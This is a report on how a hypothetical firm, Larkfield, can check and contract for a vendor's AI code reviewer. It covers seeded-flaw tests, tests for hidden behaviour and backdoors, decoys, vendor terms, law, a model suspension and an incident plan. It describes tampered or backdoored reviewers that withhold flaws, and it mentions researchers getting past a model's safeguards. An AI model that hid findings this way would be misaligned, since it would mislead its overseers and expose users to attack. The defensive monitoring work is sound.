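Suppose first that Larkfield has 20 employees, four of them developers, and makes 50 code changes a month. Nobody works on security full-time.

| Claim | What the small firm does | Who and how often | Yearly cost |
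|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Fixes tool versions, checks signatures and delays ordinary updates by a few days | Lead developer, at each update | $2,400 |
| Right model | Buys directly from the vendor and compares new answers with saved ones | Lead developer, monthly | $1,300 |
| No hidden behaviour | Runs no tests, but limits what each tool can read and change | Lead developer, yearly | $800 |
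| Complete findings | Plants 40 flaws per round and has a person read every change to payment and permission code | Lead developer, with two rounds a year and two hours of reading a week | $18,000 |
| Honest incident reports | Hides decoy credentials and reads the vendor's security notices | Operations manager, monthly | $1,200 |

The total is about $24,000. With forty seeds per round, the firm can detect only a large drop in quality. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 50% takes about 36 seeds per round, and a rise to 30% would usually go unnoticed. The two hours of weekly reading are therefore the most valuable item, because they work even if the reviewer is compromised. The firm can't afford an outside tester and must rely on the audit reports that the vendor gives all its customers.

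At 300 employees, Larkfield has a security team of four and makes 1,000 changes a month.

| Claim | What the mid-sized company does | Who and how often | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Keeps approved versions on its own mirror and checks signatures and public logs | Security engineer, at each release | $15,000 |
| Right model | Tests whether the hosted reviewer has changed, at varied times of day | Automatic, weekly, with an engineer to follow up alarms | $6,000 |
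| No hidden behaviour | Scans the log reader's weights, and tests the coding agent on prompts with and without the company's name | Security engineer, at each new model version | $12,000 |
| Complete findings | Plants 290 flaws per round, sends every change to a second model and investigates disagreements | Security team and an outside tester, with two rounds a year and daily reviews | $132,000 |
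| Honest incident reports | Plants decoys, joins a shared audit and rehearses a vendor breach | Head of security and a shared auditor, with two rehearsals and one audit a year | $15,000 |

This programme costs $180,000. In the fourth row, seeds account for $58,000, ten hours of human review a week for $50,000, and the second model, at $2 a change, for $24,000. The outside tester should write some of the seeds so that no single employee knows the whole answer key. Someone other than the person who chose the vendor should report the results.

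A bank or public agency with thousands of staff can also pay for evidence that smaller customers have no way to obtain.

| Claim | What the bank or agency does | Who and how often | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Requires build records and has the harness rebuilt from source | Outside firm, at each major release | $100,000 |
| Right model | Requires attestation that covers the weights, or pays an independent host to re-run a sample of answers | Automatic at each connection, or daily samples | $200,000 |
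| No hidden behaviour | Sends specialists to test the weights on the vendor's premises | Outside specialists, at each major model release | $300,000 |
| Complete findings | Plants 500 flaws per round, uses two more reviewers and formally verifies its permission rules | Separate internal test team, with quarterly rounds and daily reviews | $1.2 million |
| Honest incident reports | Shares a moderate-level audit with nine similar institutions and keeps an investigator on call | Outside auditor, yearly, and the investigator when needed | $200,000 |

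The bank spends $2 million, more than 80 times as much as the small firm, and gets much better evidence that it has the right file and the right model. Its evidence against hidden behaviour is better by a smaller margin, because even specialists with full access to the weights can miss a subtle backdoor.

### Terms that make checking possible

Larkfield's contract should require notice of anything that could change the reviewer's answers, including new weights, compression, hidden instructions and safety filters, because these can change while the model's name stays the same. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new safety filter for its Fable 5 model. When the filter blocks a request, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warns that the filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging,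 which is much of what a code reviewer does. Larkfield should have every answer labelled with the model that wrote it. Otherwise it might mistake a disclosed switch between models for tampering, or average two models' test scores as if they came from the same model.

Larkfield also needs fixed versions, so that it can repeat a test on the same model. When the vendor replaces a version, it should keep the old one available for perhaps 90 days, so that Larkfield can run the same seeds through both. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a register of the model versions an organisation has tested and approved.

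The vendor should have to report an incident once it has good reason to suspect that someone has changed a model, server or release that Larkfield uses, even if no data has leaked. The first notice, due within 24 hours, could be brief, with details to follow. This clause can't make a vendor recognise a breach. In the Hugging Face case, a 24-hour deadline would not have started until OpenAI understood the early warnings it had received.

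Larkfield and the vendor should both keep logs. Larkfield's logs should include every request and answer, with the time, the model version and the vendor's identifier for the request, and should be stored where the vendor's tools can't change them. The vendor should record which server and which build of the model handled each request, and keep those records for at least a year, because faults like Novita's can go unnoticed for months. These records don't need to include the text of the prompts, so keeping them longer adds little privacy risk.

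Larkfield should get explicit permission to use seeded flaws, decoys and identity tests. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to reverse engineer the service but don't specify whether that includes statistical tests of the model's identity. Larkfield should also ask for the right to publish its results, because customers who can't compare results may each dismiss the same fault as bad luck. A vendor could reasonably ask for time to fix a problem before it is published.

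### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered in 2026

A customer who doesn't negotiate gets the two companies' published terms. As of November 2026, Anthropic's commercial terms contained no promise to announce model changes or keep a version available, though Anthropic does email customers when it updates the terms. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* does promise notice of an update that materially reduces what the service can do.

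Separate documents, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) and OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), cover breach notices and audits. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' legal terms, summarises OpenAI's rules on liability and suspension in *OpenAI Business Terms*.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | No promise of notice in the commercial terms | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality, then five business days to respond |
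| Breach notice | Within 48 hours, if the breach affects personal data | "Without undue delay", if the breach affects personal data |
| Customer audits | At the customer's expense, normally once a year, with a scope both sides accept | At the customer's expense, at most once a year, or a summary of OpenAI's own audit reports where the law allows |
| Use of audit results | Only to satisfy regulators or confirm compliance with the data terms | Confidential to OpenAI |
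| Limit on liability | The previous 12 months' fees, excluding the cost of a substitute service | An amount tied to the previous 12 months' spending |

Both companies' breach clauses cover only personal data, so they wouldn't require either company to tell Larkfield if an intruder made the reviewer ignore refund flaws without touching that data. The audit clauses are also too narrow. They cover compliance with the data terms but don't mention whether the promised model is running. The limits on audit results also make it hard for Larkfield to warn other customers.

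Bills are no easier to check. In a version of OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, customers accept charges based on OpenAI's own calculation of their usage. Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and doesn't guarantee that answers are accurate or complete, so a missed vulnerability would not by itself breach the contract.

Anthropic does offer customers some useful safeguards as standard. It will supply its outside auditors' reports and a summary of its latest penetration test on request. It allows a second audit within the year if there are signs that it has broken the data terms, and it covers its own costs when an audit follows a personal data breach. It also promises not to train models on customers' content, which should keep Larkfield's seeds out of the next model.

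A bank that spends millions can often negotiate better terms, while a 20-person firm usually has to accept the standard ones. Anthropic can change its standard terms with 30 days' notice, so a customer that wins a concession should put it in a signed amendment stating that later updates don't override it. If Larkfield can get only two concessions, it should choose notice of suspected tampering and access to the vendor's records of past requests. It can partly make up for the other missing terms with its own tests, but it has no substitute for these two.

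### The right to learn about past runs

Suppose the vendor discovers in September that some of its servers ran altered software for 12 days in June. Larkfield sent the reviewer about 400 code changes in those 12 days. If the vendor's records show that the affected servers handled a tenth of them, Larkfield needs to recheck about 40 changes instead of all 400.

SC Media's commentary on testing contracts proposes a retrospective right. When a serious defect comes to light, the customer can ask the supplier to compare its past runs with the faulty configuration and report which were affected. The commentary is about companies that test AI models, but the same clause would suit a security tool vendor.

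The right depends on two other terms, the dated record of every run described earlier and a duty to notify customers about faults in shared equipment, including faults found during someone else's work. Most incident clauses apply only when something goes wrong in the customer's own project. The duty can be limited to serious defects in systems that the customer's runs passed through, so that customers don't receive many notices about minor bugs.

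A useful notice lists the affected runs and their dates, the safeguard that failed, any contact with outside networks, and the evidence the supplier has not yet found or examined. Suppliers that haven't prepared may be unable to provide these details. Their logs may have expired, or the team that ran the test may not know which configuration another team had installed.

An intruder could also have altered the vendor's records. Larkfield can partly check them by using its own log to see whether the vendor's list accounts for every request Larkfield sent in June, but it can't confirm which server handled each one.

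### What the law adds

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives financial companies the strongest position. It covers payment companies as well as banks, so it would apply to Larkfield if it held an EU licence. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the customer and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. The contract must also require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and it must include an exit plan with a transition period. DORA lets financial companies share audits.

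OpenAI's standard terms allow one audit a year and let OpenAI send a summary instead. That is unlikely to satisfy DORA for a critical function, so a bank would need a separate agreement. The bank also has to report major incidents to its regulator within four hours of classifying them as major, and within 24 hours of learning of them. These deadlines don't start until the bank knows about the incident, but a vendor that takes 48 hours to notify it still delays the whole process.

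Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, and they must inform affected users. A vendor would probably have to report a tampered release of the coding agent's harness, because the law covers incidents that could put malicious code on users' systems. The law generally doesn't cover a service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, unless it is part of a product that the customer installs.

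The EU's AI Act deals with tampering more directly, but for fewer systems. Zhou and colleagues explain that Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned data and poisoned models, and Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and protect them. A code reviewer probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so Larkfield would benefit mainly from the rules on its vendor's largest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the voluntary code of practice that goes with those rules. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach of a covered model, such as the theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days, but the code doesn't entitle customers to a copy of the report.

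The United States has no general law requiring AI vendors to tell customers about tampering. Banking regulators do require a bank's service providers to notify it of an incident that seriously disrupts or degrades certain services for four hours or more. An AI reviewer that responds promptly but leaves flaws out of its reports might not obviously meet that test. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state rather than to customers. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up a federal clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part.

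The United Kingdom has no general AI law either. Its financial regulators expect banks' contracts for important outsourced services to include audit and exit rights. Under UK and EU data protection law, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must report a breach of that data "without undue delay". OpenAI's clause matches this legal minimum, and Anthropic's sets a more specific limit of 48 hours.

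None of this gives an ordinary customer a right to check what it is buying. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the AI Act, the ISO 42001 standard, the US government's AI risk framework and China's rules for generative AI, and found that none gives customers a right to check the model or the bill. Where these texts cover the supply chain, they address malicious components that reach the vendor, but not the possibility that the vendor serves something other than what it sold. The comparison did not include DORA. A bank could use DORA's inspection rights to check a model's identity, but the regulation doesn't mention that kind of check.

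It is also unclear who pays when an AI agent causes damage. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reviewed the Hugging Face breach and called the law on autonomous systems unsettled worldwide, according to Help Net Security. It warned that organisations without strict governance and real human oversight of their agents could be liable for negligence. OpenAI and Hugging Face resolved their own case without establishing who should pay for damage in future cases.

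### Losing a model overnight

A customer can lose its security tool even if nobody has tampered with it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

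The models had been available for three days. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it, saying that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic built the new safety filter, and access returned on 1 July.

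If Larkfield's reviewer had run on Fable 5, it would have been unavailable for more than 18 days, during which Larkfield would normally make about 600 code changes. If one change in a hundred has a serious flaw, about six of those 600 would have one. A release system that lets changes through when the reviewer doesn't respond would have put all six into production, compared with one or two when the reviewer is working. Larkfield should set the system to block changes when the reviewer is unavailable, and let a named person approve urgent ones by hand.

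Access to the same model through another company would not have helped, because the suspension covered every customer, and access returned on Anthropic's own platform before it returned on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. An older Anthropic model would have worked, because the order did not cover the company's other models. A model on Larkfield's own servers would also have kept running. A second American vendor offers less protection against this risk than it seems to. That same month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the administration (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

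The customer bears any losses from such an interruption, because Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend access without liability when the law requires it to or when it reasonably believes that its services are under attack. A future order might apply only to some of Larkfield's staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

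### The day the vendor comes under suspicion

Larkfield should decide in advance which events will start the plan. Good candidates are a warning from the vendor, a login attempt with a decoy password, a failed signature check, or a test in which the reviewer misses every seed in one class. The security engineer on duty should be able to start the plan without asking an executive, since a false alarm only slows releases for a day or two.

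1. **Cut access.** Pause releases, block the vendor's tools from the network and cancel their access tokens. Leave affected machines switched on, because shutting them down erases evidence in memory.
2. **Replace credentials.** Working from a machine the tools never touched, change every password and key they could read. Start with those that control payments and software releases.
3. **Preserve evidence.** While one person changes the keys, another copies logs, installed files, and past requests and answers to storage outside the vendor's reach, and records their hashes.
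4. **Switch tools.** Start the second tool that the team has already tested, and have a person approve each urgent release.
5. **Recheck past verdicts.** Look for flaws the reviewer may have withheld and intrusions the log reader may have missed.
6. **Decide when to return.** Set the conditions before the vendor's explanation arrives.

Canceling the contract immediately could destroy evidence. Anthropic's terms give it 30 days after termination to delete a customer's data, and it returns a copy only if the customer asks within that time. It can keep data needed to resolve a dispute. Larkfield should therefore stop using the service but keep the account open, ask for its data, and tell the vendor in writing that there is a dispute and that the vendor must preserve its records. OpenAI's data addendum lets the customer choose between return and deletion, but only for personal data, so source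 code may need a separate request.

Rechecking takes the most time. In 90 days the reviewer would have handled about 3,000 changes, of which about 30 had serious flaws. Larkfield should examine the current code before it goes through old changes, because later work will have replaced some of them. If 300 changes affected payments or permissions and a person needs half an hour for each, reading them takes 150 hours, or about a week for four people. The second tool can examine the rest. If the recheck finds flaws that the reviewer should have caught, Larkfield should go back further than 90 days.

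Attackers may already have used a flaw that Larkfield repairs now. The team should search the logs from the same period with a tool from another source, because the suspect log reader came from the same vendor as the reviewer.

Larkfield can return to the vendor once it knows the cause, someone other than the vendor has confirmed the repair, and the reviewer has passed a test with fresh seeds in every important class. It needs to know the cause because even a perfect result on the seeded test wouldn't rule out a narrow omission. For the first month after returning, Larkfield should also run the second tool on every change. If the vendor can't find the cause, Larkfield might use the reviewer only for code that can't affect payments or customer data. If the vendor has the relevant records but refuses to share them, Larkfield should look for another vendor.

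The team should rehearse the plan at least once a year, and each rehearsal should cover the loss of the vendor's control panel. The Cloud Security Alliance's review divides its advice into measures for the next week, month and quarter. Larkfield could likewise list every credential the tools can read in the first week, test the switch to the second tool in the first month, and renegotiate the contract in the first quarter.

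### Is a second vendor worth the cost?

The main objection to this arrangement is that every extra vendor costs money and gives attackers another way in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends comparing several models but acknowledges that this is complex, takes more resources and may not be practical where the risk is lower.

The objection is weak for Larkfield, the mid-sized customer. It makes 12,000 changes a year, of which about 120 contain a serious flaw. If each tool misses 20% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer alone misses 24 and the two tools together miss about 14, so the second tool catches about ten more serious flaws a year. If the second tool costs $49,000 a year in fees and staff time, and its vendor has a 2% chance each year of leaking Larkfield's code at a cost of $1 million, the expected cost of a leak is $20,000 and the total is $69,000.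 That is about $7,000 for each extra flaw caught, and a single serious flaw in a payment system could cost far more.

The objection is much stronger for the small firm. Its 600 changes a year contain about six serious flaws, and a second vendor would catch one more roughly every two years. If fees, staff time and the risk of a leak came to $14,000 a year, each extra flaw caught would cost about $29,000. The firm would probably do better to spend the money on more human reading of payment code and accept that its releases will stop if it loses the reviewer.

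These figures depend heavily on the assumed correlation and the cost of a leak. They also average over good and bad years, and most of the extra flaws the second tool catches are ones the reviewer missed through ordinary mistakes, not tampering. In the rare year when someone makes the reviewer withhold everything, the second tool would catch about 96 of the 120 flaws. A company that could not survive such a year might reasonably pay more for the second tool than the average benefit would justify.

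If the second tool can only read code and report flaws, the main added danger is a leak. Larkfield can reduce that risk by removing passwords and customer data before it sends anything.

If Larkfield ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it would not have to send its code to another AI company. If suitable servers cost $20 an hour and the model reviewed each day's changes in three hours overnight, this would cost about $22,000 a year, close to the $24,000 assumed for a hosted second model. Larkfield would have to maintain the servers and check the model's score on its seeds. But its staff would use the emergency tool every day, so they would already know its weaknesses when they had to rely on it.
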